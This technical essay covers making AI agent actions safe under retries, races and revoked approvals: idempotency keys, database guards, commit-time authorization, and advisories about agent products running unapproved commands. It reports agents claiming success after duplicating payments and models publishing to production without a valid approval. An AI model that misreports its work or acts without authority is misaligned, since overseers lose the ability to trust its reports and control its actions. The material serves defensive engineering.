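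Code placed before an `interrupt()` call runs again when the node resumes, which still surprises people. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, Setu described nodes whose opening code was supposed to run exactly once before a person checked the work. Setu found an internal flag that shows whether a node is resuming, but the flag also turns on during ordinary retries, so it can't distinguish a resume from a retry. The workaround was to split each node in two, which Setu called "ceremony forced by the runtime".

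LangChain recommends splitting nodes where possible, or moving side effects after the interrupt. Splitting doesn't help if a node fails after making a payment but before LangGraph records the node as finished, because a retry then repeats the payment. LangChain also advises developers to read prices, stock and policies again after a long pause.

Rerunning a node can also match an answer to the wrong question, because LangGraph matches stored answers to the node's `interrupt()` calls by position. Suppose a node has two `interrupt()` calls, the first for a question about the refund and the second for a question about an e-mail. If a changed condition makes the rerun skip the first call, LangGraph returns the refund answer for the e-mail question.

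LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK passed Khan's resume probe because they save completed work and reuse it. Temporal also records the result of each external operation, which it calls an activity, and reuses it when replaying a workflow. Khan ran the same four kinds of probe on Temporal, with automatic retries limited to a single attempt. An effect that came before an approval happened exactly once, even after Khan forced Temporal to replay the whole history.

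The other faults remained. A parallel activity took effect while the workflow waited for approval, though nothing in Temporal's documentation implies that it would wait. An activity that outlived its deadline still completed. Cancellation worked only for activities that sent heartbeats, the regular signals Temporal uses to deliver cancellation requests. Moving an agent to such an engine would fix repeated effects on resume, but the shop would still need a gate for approvals. When Khan put the same wrapper around Temporal's activities, it held back the parallel effect.

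### Idempotency keys

Crashes, timeouts and resumes all leave it unclear whether a payment such as a refund went through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that a scaffold can't always solve this by checking the order and resending the refund only if none appears there.

Suppose a refund request times out at time t₀. Either it was lost, or it is delayed and will take effect at t₀ + δ. Once a refund takes effect, it can take up to λ seconds to appear in the scaffold's checks. To ensure that a lost refund is completed within T seconds, the scaffold must resend the request by t₀ + T. If δ is greater than T + λ, its checks can't distinguish the two cases by then. It therefore resends in both, and if the original request was only delayed, the customer is refunded twice and receives $160 in total.

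If the payment company guarantees that no request takes longer than Δ seconds, the scaffold can wait for Δ + λ after the timeout and then check whether the payment went through. Few services publish such a limit. A better remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the scaffold sends with the request and every retry. The company executes at most one request per key and answers any repeat with the original result. The scaffold can then resend until it gets an answer, and if the original request arrives late, it can't cause a second payment because it carries the same key.

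Li tested nine recent models on simulated services in 25,930 episodes that included lost replies, late requests and double deliveries. The strongest models, told to act exactly once, duplicated a write in 0.5% of episodes when only the confirmation was lost, because they checked for the write before retrying. Better models help in that case, but they cannot see a request that is still in transit. When the original request was still on its way, the strongest models duplicated the write in 56% of episodes, and when the network delivered a request twice, they did so in 74%.

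Offering keys on every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. When the tool accepted a key, the models used one in 98% of episodes. Every remaining duplicate came from a first attempt without a key or a retry with a different key. The scaffold should therefore create the key itself and attach it before the first attempt. When a component did this, agents completed the task exactly once in 99% of episodes.

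Whether a retry gets the same key as the original request depends on how the scaffold builds the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's id, the type of action, the contents of the request and a time bucket. The time bucket keeps a new refund next month from being mistaken for a repeat. But with five-minute buckets, a retry after 30 seconds has a one in ten chance of landing in the next bucket and getting a new key, and a retry after a ten-minute approval always gets a new one. Including the agent's id also gives two helpers different keys for the same refund.

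Khan prefers a key that names the business action, such as `refund:1042`. For an order with two broken lamps, the key would also need to identify the item. Ids issued by the framework are convenient, but the builder has to check that they stay the same when a step runs again.

When a service accepts no keys, *Verified Tool Calls* falls back on checking before each retry and describes the remaining risk as a small window. Judging by Li's 56%, that window can be large when requests arrive late. With such a service, it is safer to stop after a timeout and ask a person to check with the payment company.

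SoundGate refuses any second submission of a released refund, even a retry that the payment company would have recognised as a repeat by its key. If the company accepts keys, the shop could let the gate release a retry that carries the original key, provided the run hasn't been cancelled. That would recover the refund lost in a crash without paying it twice.

An agent's own report is a poor way to find duplicates. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect. A shop, for example, has to compare its orders with the payment company's records to find out who was paid twice.

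## Keeping the checked facts true until the write

An idempotency key stops the agent's own retry from paying a refund twice, but it doesn't prevent the stale refund, because the clerk's $80 and the agent's $80 are separate requests with separate keys. To prevent that, the system must either keep the facts the check relied on true until the write, or make the write fail if they have changed.

### Tasks that rely on an earlier read

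Lilienthal and Hong, who measured the 1.70-second gap between tool calls, also studied how many ordinary tasks contain such a gap and what can shrink it. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, starts from 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. They removed the tasks designed to test planted instructions and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then checked each task's reference sequence of tool calls by hand and labelled the task vulnerable if an earlier call read something, a later call assumed it was unchanged, and a change in between could make that assumption false. By this definition, which doesn't require that such a change actually occurred, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable.

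They tried three countermeasures, with GPT-4o as the main model. Prompt rewriting changes the user's request before the agent plans. For example, a request to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open it only if it exists at the time of access. This reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The small effect isn't surprising, because the agent still has the same tools. If one tool finds files and another opens them, the agent has to call both, and the file can change in between. At best, the new wording makes the agent check again just before it acts, which leaves less time for the file to change.

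The second countermeasure was a monitor. GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and listed pairs of tools that could form a risky read followed by a write, and the monitor halted the agent when a listed pair came up. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned itself. A tool's description doesn't show which record a call will touch or why the agent is making it.

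The third was to merge a risky pair of operations into a single tool. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the two operations from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer runs between them. For an order that changes once every ten minutes on average, the chance that it changes during the gap falls from about 1 in 350 to about 1 in 8,600.

Merging the check and the write into one tool can close the gap only if the tool tests the fact and makes the change in one atomic operation. Two old calls back to back in one function still leave 70 milliseconds in which someone else can write. The merged tool also has to test the right fact. In one logged run, the agent read a colleague's web page, composed a list of employees' hobbies and called the tool that posts to the company's site. The monitor replaced that call with `get_and_post_webpage`, but the model had already written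 the text. Fetching the page again before posting doesn't help unless the tool compares it with what the model read.

With all three countermeasures in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may count only the sequences that the monitor recognised, since 14% of 55 is about eight. If so, most of the vulnerable runs went uncounted.

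### Web pages that change before the click

Rashidi's survey of 39 papers on execution security contains only one other paper on TOCTOU, a study of agents that operate a web browser. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites that change while the agent is planning. A subscription pop-up can cover the link the agent is about to click, a ticket price can rise from $500 to $700, past the user's $600 limit, or a one-time password or similar challenge can expire.

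All ten agents failed every test with changing data or expiring codes. Three of them avoided the layout faults because they choose page elements by identifier instead of by screen position. If the element is gone, their click usually fails, whereas a click at fixed coordinates lands on whatever is there now.

Jiang and colleagues then tried two remedies on one of the agents. The first was a warning in its instructions to be careful about page updates, which made no measurable difference. The second was a monitor that records relevant page changes during planning and cancels the action if there are any. With the monitor, the fault did not occur in any of the 14 tests, each run ten times, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

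About 0.13 seconds still passed between the monitor's last check and the click. When the researchers timed page changes to fall within that gap, they succeeded in 5 of 2,000 attempts. The monitor can also cancel a safe action because an advertisement has refreshed. A web page is only a copy of the server's data, so the monitor can't detect a price increase that hasn't yet reached the page.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action with a precondition, such as a fingerprint of the target button, and perform the action only if the precondition still holds. Databases already support this kind of conditional action.

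### Checking at the moment of writing

The obvious way to keep a checked fact true is to lock the record it came from. The agent locks order 1042 when reading it, and nobody else can change the order until the refund is done. But if the model thinks for a minute, or a manager takes an hour to approve, clerks and customers have to wait that long to change the order.

Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed letting everyone work without locks and looking for conflicts at the end. Their method applies to transactions, groups of reads and writes that take effect together or not at all. Each transaction has up to three phases:

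1. Read: the transaction reads what it needs and makes its changes on private copies.
2. Validation: the database looks for any transaction that finished after this one began and wrote something that this one read.
3. Write: if there is none, the private copies become the shared data. Otherwise the transaction starts again.

In the simplest version, a transaction validates and writes inside one critical section, which is code that only one transaction can run at a time. This ensures that no other write can happen between the two steps. A merged tool that just makes two calls in quick succession lacks this guarantee.

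The method is called optimistic because it relies on conflicts being rare. If a transaction keeps failing, Kung and Robinson let it restart while it holds the critical section, so that no other transaction can write until it finishes. That is tolerable for a short program but not for an agent whose restart includes a model call or a manager's decision. Suppose any change to an order cancels a pending approval, the order changes every ten minutes on average, and approval takes ten minutes. Only 37% of approvals would finish before the order changed, and the average refund would have to go to the manager 2.7 times. A builder therefore has to decide which changes count as conflicts.

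Few agents run inside one database transaction from their first read to their last write. A more common tool is the conditional write, a single statement that tests a condition and changes the record only if it holds. It works like compare-and-swap, but on stored records instead of a location in memory. Web services offer it through HTTP's `If-Match` header, and the cloud database DynamoDB offers it through condition expressions.

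### Three ways to promote a snapshot

Zheng and colleagues use the example of an agent that promotes a snapshot, meaning that it makes a saved copy of a dataset the official one. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation, isn't promoted yet and is at version 17. In SQL, the standard database language, the agent's tool could make the change in three ways (simplified here to ordinary columns):

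```
-- unconditional
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'snap-9';

-- version guard
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'snap-9' AND version = 17;

-- predicate guard
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'snap-9' AND promoted = false
  AND validation = 'PASSED' AND policy = 'ALLOWED'
  AND integrity = 'OK';
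```

Suppose a second validation run fails while the model is composing its call. The row moves to version 18 with `validation = 'FAILED'`. The unconditional update still promotes the failed snapshot. The version guard changes nothing because the row is no longer at version 17. The predicate guard also changes nothing, because the snapshot no longer counts as passed.

Suppose instead that an auditing program updates a counter in the same row. The row again moves to version 18, but the snapshot is as good as before. The version guard still blocks the promotion and the agent has to start again, while the predicate guard allows the promotion.

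These guards also work when two writes arrive together. In its default mode, the PostgreSQL database makes an update wait if another transaction is changing the row, then tests the `WHERE` clause again on the new version of the row.

The scaffold has to check how many rows the `UPDATE` changed, because SQL doesn't treat one that matches no rows as an error. If the tool returns "done" whenever there was no error, the model will report a promotion that never happened.

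A refund needs one more step, because the money moves at the payment company and not in the shop's database. The worker can first reserve the refund with a conditional write:

```
UPDATE order_items SET refund_state = 'reserved'
WHERE order_id = 1042 AND item = 'lamp' AND refund_state = 'none';
```

If the update changes one row, the worker sends the payment with its idempotency key. If it changes none, someone else has already reserved or paid the refund. The reservation prevents the stale refund only if the clerk's screen makes the same reservation before it pays. If the payment company rejects the request, the worker sets the state back to `none`. If the outcome is unknown, the state should stay `reserved` until someone finds out whether the payment went through.

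### How the guards compare

Zheng and colleagues built a test system called ShiftGuard to compare guards on equal terms. It covers sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an artifact (a stored file) or granting a role. Each fault has two similar-looking versions, only one of which makes the operation unsafe. A guard that refuses everything would do well on the unsafe versions but badly on the safe ones.

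In the main test, on PostgreSQL, a script proposed the correct operation and a second program changed the data between the check and the write. The test ran each guard on 3,520 decisions: 1,600 with harmful changes, 1,600 with harmless ones and 320 with no change. The preflight check in the table reads the row, tests it in the application and then writes unconditionally. The global epoch guard uses one counter for the whole database and refuses the write if anything has changed.

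| Method | Harmful changes that led to an unsafe write | Harmless changes that blocked a safe write | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct write | 100% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| preflight check | 100% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| global epoch guard | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| version guard, number held by the scaffold | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| row lock | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |
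| serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |

Across all 3,520 decisions, direct writes and preflight checks were each unsafe 45.5% of the time. The preflight check did no better than no check because the test made every change just after the check ran. When changes came at random times, the preflight check did far better. The version guard blocked 80% of the harmless changes because 1,280 of the 1,600 touched the row and raised its version. The other 320 changed only a log elsewhere.

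Blocking safe work matters more as the database gets busier. With sixteen programs writing at once and 70% of their changes harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of their attempts with the predicate guard, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the global epoch guard. These percentages depend on the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose, so a shop would need to count how often changes to its own orders are harmless to estimate its own results. The differences in speed between the guards are negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

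### Version numbers copied by the model

The version guard's perfect safety record holds only if the scaffold supplies the version number. In many designs, the scaffold instead shows the model the number, such as 17, and the model copies it into an `expected_version` field in its tool call.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three small open models through both designs. None of the decisions led to an unsafe write when the scaffold held the version number, but 4.9% did when the model supplied it. For example, the model may write 18 although the scaffold showed it 17. If a failed validation then moves the row to version 18, the condition `version = 18` matches, and the guard lets the bad snapshot through.

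Models varied greatly in how accurately they copied the version number they were shown. Phi-4-mini got it wrong in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions were unsafe. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always copied it correctly, and at most 1.1% of their decisions were unsafe. Today's strongest models are probably more accurate still, but there's no need to rely on a model for this, because the scaffold can store the version number when it serves the read and attach it to the write.

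The stored version number must come from the read that the decision was based on. If the tool fetches the row again just before writing, to get the latest version, and uses that number in the condition, the guard covers only the few milliseconds between that fetch and the write. The failed validation would then pass, because the tool would have picked up version 18 in the second fetch.

### Conditions missing from the predicate

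A predicate guard tests only the conditions that someone wrote down. Zheng and colleagues left five hazards out of their predicates on purpose, and the predicate guard let the unsafe write through in every trial of all five:

| Operation | What changed after the read | Where |
|---|---|---|
| promote a snapshot | someone promoted a newer snapshot | same row |
| grant a role | the approval expired | same row |
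| rotate a credential | another rotation started | same row |
| delete an artifact | a job started to use it | another table |
| add workers to a job | the shared quota ran out | another table |

The version guard stopped the first three because each raised the row's version. It therefore protects against changes to the row that nobody anticipated, which is the main argument for it despite all the safe work it blocks. Neither guard stopped the last two. The global epoch guard didn't either, because its counter doesn't cover the tables that changed.

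Mistakes inside a predicate do similar damage. When Zheng and colleagues removed the policy condition, every concurrent policy change got through. Removing the integrity condition let nothing through, because the check for an effect that had already happened covered the same cases. A builder can do the same by deleting one condition at a time and checking that some test fails. If none does, either the condition is redundant or the tests are missing a case.

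*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of guard. When a version number changes, its system, ATR, rechecks the proposed action instead of refusing it automatically. In the paper's example, an agent proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. If the limit drops to £90, the refund goes ahead. If it drops to £50, or another worker has already paid, the system blocks the refund. If the customer's display name changes, the system updates the name and continues. If someone corrects the record to show that the product wasn't defective, the agent has to plan again.

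ATR also has a cautious default for facts without a written condition. The scaffold can link everything the model read to the pending action. If a linked input changes and no precise condition covers it, the agent plans again or the system blocks the action. This brings back some of the version guard's unnecessary refusals, but only for facts without a condition.

The method depends on those links. When Lyu and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of the critical ones, 9.97% of unsafe actions got through. With complete links, ATR made the right decision in all 210,000 runs, but those runs repeated only 15 cases, and the developers had written both the conditions and the correct answers for them.

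### When the facts are in another table

The deletion hazard looks easy to fix. An artifact is safe to delete if no job refers to it, so the update can look in the table of references:

```
UPDATE artifacts SET deleted = true
WHERE id = 'a-7' AND deleted = false
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM refs WHERE artifact_id = 'a-7');
```

Zheng and colleagues tested this version too. It stopped all 100 deletions when the new reference was already in the table. When the two operations overlapped, it stopped none:

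| Job that needs the artifact | Deletion |
|---|---|
| locks the artifact's row and adds a reference | |
| | starts, and waits for the row |
| commits and releases the row | |
| | finds no reference and deletes the artifact |

The reference is in the database by the time the deletion goes ahead, but the deletion doesn't find it. PostgreSQL gives each statement a fixed view of the data as it stood when the statement began, and the deletion began before the job committed.

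The underlying problem is write skew, in which two transactions each read data the other is about to change, then write to different places. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (1995) lists it among the anomalies that distinguish database isolation levels. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) explains it with two doctors, Alice and Bob, at a hospital that needs at least one doctor on call. Both ask to go off call at the same moment. Each transaction counts two doctors on call, concludes that one can leave, and updates one doctor's row. Because the rows are different, the database detects no conflict, and nobody is left on call.

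The shop's $100 daily cap fails the same way if two agents read the day's total before either records its $80. A version guard on each order doesn't help, because neither order has changed.

Zheng and colleagues repaired the deletion by making both sides lock the same row before they look at anything:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT id FROM artifacts WHERE id = 'a-7' FOR UPDATE;   -- wait here
UPDATE artifacts SET deleted = true
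WHERE id = 'a-7' AND deleted = false
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM refs WHERE artifact_id = 'a-7');
COMMIT;
```

The deletion now waits in the `SELECT`. By the time the `UPDATE` begins, the job has committed, so the update sees the reference and changes no rows. If the deletion gets the lock first, the job waits, then finds that the artifact is gone and doesn't add its reference. No unsafe deletions occurred in 100 overlapping trials, and the median deletion time rose from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds.

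This repair works only if every program that adds a reference takes the lock, since a single script that skips it brings the fault back. The transaction must also run at PostgreSQL's default isolation level, where each statement gets a fresh view of the data. At the stricter repeatable read level, the whole transaction keeps the view from its first statement, so the update could still miss the reference after waiting for the lock.

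Ports and Grittner describe another remedy, which is to give the conflicting transactions a row that they all have to update. For the daily cap, the shop can keep one row per customer per day, starting at zero:

```
UPDATE daily_refunds SET total = total + 80
WHERE customer_id = 77 AND day = CURRENT_DATE AND total + 80 <= 100;
```

The second agent's update waits for the first, finds a total of $80 and changes nothing. A fact that was spread over many orders is now in one row, where a predicate guard can protect it.

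### Serializable transactions

A database can also handle the whole problem with serializable transactions, whose outcome must be the same as if they had run one at a time in some order. In any such order, the second doctor would find only one colleague on call and stay.

PostgreSQL has offered serializable isolation since version 9.1 without making transactions wait for each other's reads. It records which transactions read data that others then changed, and aborts one when the pattern could lead to a fault like write skew. In Ports and Grittner's benchmarks, this reduced performance by less than 7% compared with snapshot isolation, the weaker level it builds on. Some aborts are unnecessary, but the application has to retry after every abort. In ShiftGuard's forced races, the serializable version had to retry every time the row changed.

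Ports and Grittner argue that most teams can't find these faults by inspection, because they would have to compare every transaction with every other. One motivating case was Wisconsin's court system, which had hundreds of tables and more than 20 full-time programmers writing new queries. The problem is harder when agents write their own queries, because nobody knows in advance what the next query will be.

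A builder should check which isolation level the database actually provides. Ports and Grittner noted in 2012 that when users requested the serializable level, Oracle's database gave them snapshot isolation, a weaker level that permits write skew. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes a distributed database from Amazon that supports only snapshot isolation. Its customers avoid write skew by designing tables so that conflicting transactions have to write to the same row, or by using `FOR UPDATE`, which in this database adds the rows a transaction reads to the conflict check at commit instead of locking them.

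A serializable transaction protects only the reads and writes inside it. If the agent reads an order, runs the model for ten seconds and then opens a transaction just to write, the transaction doesn't cover the earlier read. The code must read the facts again inside the transaction and repeat the check there. Keeping the transaction open while the model runs isn't a practical alternative.

A version test during the write can't cover facts held in another system. Lyu and colleagues tested a case where the refund limit changed after validation but before the write. All 100 repetitions committed a refund above the new limit when the write tested only the order's version, and none did when it also tested the limit's version. The second test was possible because the database that applied the refund could also check the limit's version. If an outside service holds the limit, the shop needs some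 form of reservation from that service or has to accept a small gap between the check and the write.

### Telling the model why a write failed

After a guard refuses a write, the scaffold has to notify the model, and the wording of the notice affects what the model does next. Zheng and colleagues studied 1,839 cases where a harmful change had caused the refusal, so no retry could be safe. They showed four small models different notices and counted how often each model retried the write.

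| Notice | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| the version changed, with data from a copy that may lag behind | 48.2% |
| the version changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| a precondition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| which condition failed and the value found | 1.6% |

"The version changed" sounds like a minor technical fault, so trying again is a reasonable response. If the model then checks a lagging copy of the data, the old facts may even appear to be confirmed. Most of the improvement came from supplying current data and saying that a precondition had failed. Naming the condition reduced retries by another 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as the smallest difference worth caring about. But naming it is easy and also helps whoever reads the log.

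These retries are more dangerous with a version guard than with a predicate guard. A predicate guard refuses the retry for the same reason it refused the first write. But if the scaffold rereads the row after a version refusal and stores the new version number, a retry at version 18 matches, and the guard lets it promote the failed snapshot. After a version refusal, the scaffold should therefore rerun the check on the new data before it accepts another write.

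### Choosing a mechanism

The choice depends mainly on where the facts are and whether the builder can list them.

| Situation | Mechanism | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| all the facts are in the row being written, and the builder can list them | predicate guard | someone forgets a condition |
| the facts are in that row, but the builder can't list them or harmless changes are rare | version guard, with the number held by the scaffold | it refuses safe writes, and a careless retry can get past it |
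| the facts are in a few rows, and the builder knows every program that changes them | row lock that all those programs take | one program skips the lock |
| the facts are in many rows, or too many programs change them to keep track | serializable transaction that repeats the check | aborts need retries, and some databases offer only a weaker level |

If a check depends on a model's judgement, such as whether a customer's complaint is plausible, the facts it relies on are hard to express as conditions, so a version guard on the complaint is safer. Where a wrong write would do serious harm, a builder can use a predicate guard for the known conditions and ATR's cautious default for everything else.

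For the lamp refund, two predicate guards in one transaction are enough. One reserves the refund on the item's row, and the other adds $80 to the customer's daily total. If either changes no rows, the worker rolls back both and sends no refund. The clerk's screen has to run the same transaction before it issues a refund.

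## Making sure an approval still covers the effect

The two guards on the lamp refund check the item and the daily total, but not whether the manager still approves. If the manager withdraws the approval while the model is composing the call, the order doesn't change, so a version guard on it passes and the refund is paid.

Santos-Grueiro describes the same problem in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. An agent prepares to deploy a software package with a single approval, which the owner then revokes. The package, its target and its specification don't change, so the check on the resource's version succeeds and the service deploys the package against the owner's policy. A predicate guard could test both the approval and the resource if they were in the same database row, but separate services often store them, and each can change without affecting the other's version numbers.

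### Seventeen fixed advisories

Santos-Grueiro also reviewed public security advisories for three agent products: Cursor, a code editor; OpenClaw, an open-source agent; and Claude Code. Seventeen advisories describe flaws, all since fixed, that allowed an effect no valid approval covered. In twelve, the product ran something the person hadn't approved, though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the facts behind the approval had changed, but the product still relied on it.

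| Fault | Advisories | Typical fix |
|---|---|---|
| the saved approval left out a detail, such as the arguments, folder or machine | 4 | save the detail with the approval |
| the approval dialog hid part of the command | 2 | show the whole command |
| the product didn't properly compare what it ran with what the person had approved | 6 | compare them before running |
| a file, link or search path changed after the approval | 3 | test just before running that it still leads to the approved content |
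| a policy or configuration entry changed after the approval | 2 | apply the current policy, or ask again |

The vendors classified four of the last five advisories as TOCTOU faults, and none of the first twelve. A team that looks only for races would miss the larger group. The counts don't show how common each fault is in general, since thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw.

One OpenClaw fault took several attempts to fix. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), an approval recorded the command that starts a script but not the script's contents, which could change before the command ran. The first fix tied the approval to a snapshot of the file, but only for shell scripts and a few other kinds. A day later, the maintainers found and fixed two kinds it had missed. A later advisory, OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026), reports that the fixes had missed still others, because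 OpenClaw skipped the final check for any kind of script not on the list. OpenClaw now refuses such a command unless it can tie the approval to exactly one local file, so it no longer runs a script unchecked just because nobody anticipated its script runner.

Agent frameworks have similar gaps. In the versions Santos-Grueiro examined, neither LangChain's approval component nor OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, rereads the approval policy or outside facts when an approved tool runs. OpenAI's SDK looks up the decision at that point by the call's id and a fingerprint of its arguments. This helps tie the decision to the call, but it doesn't help with a changed order.

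### One justification for one effect

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is called commit-time authorization. At the commit point, at least one complete justification must hold for the exact effect. A justification has five parts:

| Part | Question at the commit point | For the lamp refund |
|---|---|---|
| grant | is there a live permission for this exact effect? | the manager's approval of $80 |
| premises | are the facts behind the permission still true? | nobody has refunded the lamp |
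| dependencies | has everything that must come first finished? | the fraud check is complete |
| binding | does the request match the effect that the permission names? | $80, order 1042, the original card |
| eligibility | may this run still act? | nobody has cancelled it |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The other three parts depend on the effect. One justification has to supply all the parts, which is stricter than finding some valid evidence for each. With J for a justification and p for a part, the two tests are:

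- whole justification: `∃J ∀p: part p of J holds now`
- part by part: `∀p ∃J: part p of J holds now`

The first implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first. The manager and supervisor who approved different versions of an order showed this earlier. Santos-Grueiro's original case concerns a change to ticket 42, which is now at version 8:

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| version when given | 7 | 8 |
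| still live? | yes | no, revoked |
| given for the current version? | no | yes |

A part-by-part check takes the live grant from approval 3 and the premise for version 8 from approval 4. Both approvals name the same change, so the binding is also valid. Each piece of evidence is genuine and current, so the check passes even though no live approval covers version 8.

Santos-Grueiro's fix labels every piece of evidence with the justification it was issued for and rejects any set with mixed labels. When Santos-Grueiro removed this check from the LangChain version, the unapproved write went through. But all the mixed cases in the paper were constructed, and none of the seventeen advisories describes one.

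The rule also permits some effects that a cruder check would block. If two managers have each approved the refund and one withdraws, the other's approval is still enough to justify it.

### When one service owns both records

If the approvals and the tickets are in one database, a single transaction can test the justification and make the change. Here is a simplified version for approval 3:

```
BEGIN;
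SELECT ticket_version FROM approvals
WHERE id = 3 AND state = 'live'
  AND ticket_id = 42 AND new_status = 'closed'
FOR UPDATE;                                   -- returns 7

UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 42 AND version = 7;                -- changes no rows

ROLLBACK;
```

The `UPDATE` changes nothing because the ticket is at version 8. With approval 4, the `SELECT` would find no live row and the worker would stop. The worker can't combine one approval's live state with the other's version, because it reads both from the same row. If both steps succeeded, the transaction would mark the approval as used and commit. `FOR UPDATE` locks the approval's row, so a revocation has to wait for the transaction to end.

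Commit-time authorization alone doesn't limit an approval to one use, so marking the approval as used is a separate decision. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, uses up a permit for an exact call even if the tool then fails. This is sensible for payments, because money may have moved even if the tool returns an error.

### Reservations between two services

When the approvals belong to another service, the ticket service can check whether approval 4 is live and then write, but a revocation can happen after the check and before the write. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models and 15 runs of each defence. When the revocation came after the last check, an unguarded write, a version guard and two kinds of recheck all let the change through every time.

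With a reservation, the approval service checks the whole justification and then issues a signed, single-use permit that names the approval, the exact effect, the ticket's version, the policy's version and an expiry time. In the same transaction as the write, the ticket service checks the permit, confirms that its number hasn't been used, and records the number as used. If a revocation reaches the approval service before the permit is issued, the service doesn't issue one.

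Revoking an approval doesn't cancel a permit that has already been issued. How long the permit can remain usable after the revocation depends on its lifetime τ and on clock error. Suppose each service's clock is within ε of true time. If the approval service issues the permit at true time t, its clock shows at most t + ε, so the expiry time is at most t + ε + τ. The ticket service's clock may be behind by ε, so it may accept the permit as late as true time t + τ + 2ε. With a lifetime of one second and clocks within a millisecond of true time, the ticket service can accept the permit for at most 1.002 seconds after the approval is revoked.

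A shorter lifetime narrows this window, but more permits expire before they are used. With sixteen workers in one client process, the typical delay between issuing a permit and using it was 342 milliseconds, and almost all permits with a 100-millisecond lifetime expired before use. Giving each worker its own process cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and over 95% of the writes then succeeded. A builder should measure this delay before choosing a lifetime.

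*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a design in which a revocation normally has to arrive before the system admits a call in order to block it. A deployment that needs a later cutoff can pass the permission's generation number to a final guard, which checks it again immediately before the effect.

### How agents and frameworks fared

In the OpenHands tests, agents fixed two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, and then published the result. Santos-Grueiro's release service held separate approvals for production and for staging, a test environment. In some runs, the service revoked the production approval after the agent had read it, without notifying the agent.

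When the service checked only that the repository hadn't changed, the three strongest models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) published to production without a valid approval in all 12 runs. Their code passed its tests each time. When the service also checked the approval, no production release went out in any of the 12 runs. In 11, the agent published to staging instead, as its instructions allowed, and in one it stopped. In all 12 runs with a valid approval, the agent published normally. Two smaller models rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

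The refusals are expected, because the service enforces the same rule that defines an unauthorised release. The more useful findings are that capable agents can recover from a refusal and that none of the three models checked the approval's status before first trying to publish.

Telling the agent helps if the message arrives in time. In another set of tasks without enforcement, Sonnet completed an unauthorised change in 30 of 36 runs when it received no signal, in 22 when it had only a status tool, and in none when it received a notice. GPT used the status tool far more, which cut its runs with an unauthorised change from 25 to 2.

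In LangChain, however, the model may get no chance to react to a change. LangChain shows the model the current state when it requests a write, a person approves later, and the write runs as soon as the workflow resumes. Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the facts after the request in 23 runs, and LangChain applied all 28 pending writes without valid authority. In matching runs, an added check refused all 28. The four larger models then read the state again in all 20 of their runs and made 19 authorised writes. A better model couldn't have prevented the original faults, because no model ran between the change and the write.

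Benchmarks can hide the problem too. When Santos-Grueiro revoked an approval just before the agent's change in three τ-bench tasks, the official scorer gave full credit to every unauthorised change because it compares only the final database, which is the same whether or not the approval was still valid.

Selecting a complete justification took only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on average than a simpler authorisation check. The whole path, including the reservation and the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, most of it spent on calls between services and saving records to disk.

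### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro proved properties of the core design in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. In the model, other parties can revoke approvals, change versions and cancel runs between any two steps. The proofs show that every effect committed through the protected service had a complete justification when it was committed, and that a reservation works at most once and only for its exact effect.

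They cover the design but not crash recovery, policy changes, or the Python services that implement the design. They also rest on assumptions that a builder has to make true.

The issuers of evidence must be honest and must never reuse a label. If an approval service labels an approval as version 8 when the manager gave it at version 7, the evidence forms a complete justification and the unapproved change goes through. Signatures don't prevent this, because the approval service signs the incorrect label.

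The policy must also name every fact that matters. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) tests a similar check at the commit point. The check allowed all 700 harmless cases in an outside test suite and handled every kind of change it was built to represent. But it permitted invalid effects in 25% of the attack suite, because those cases depended on facts its description left out. OpenClaw's missing script types are a smaller example of the same problem.

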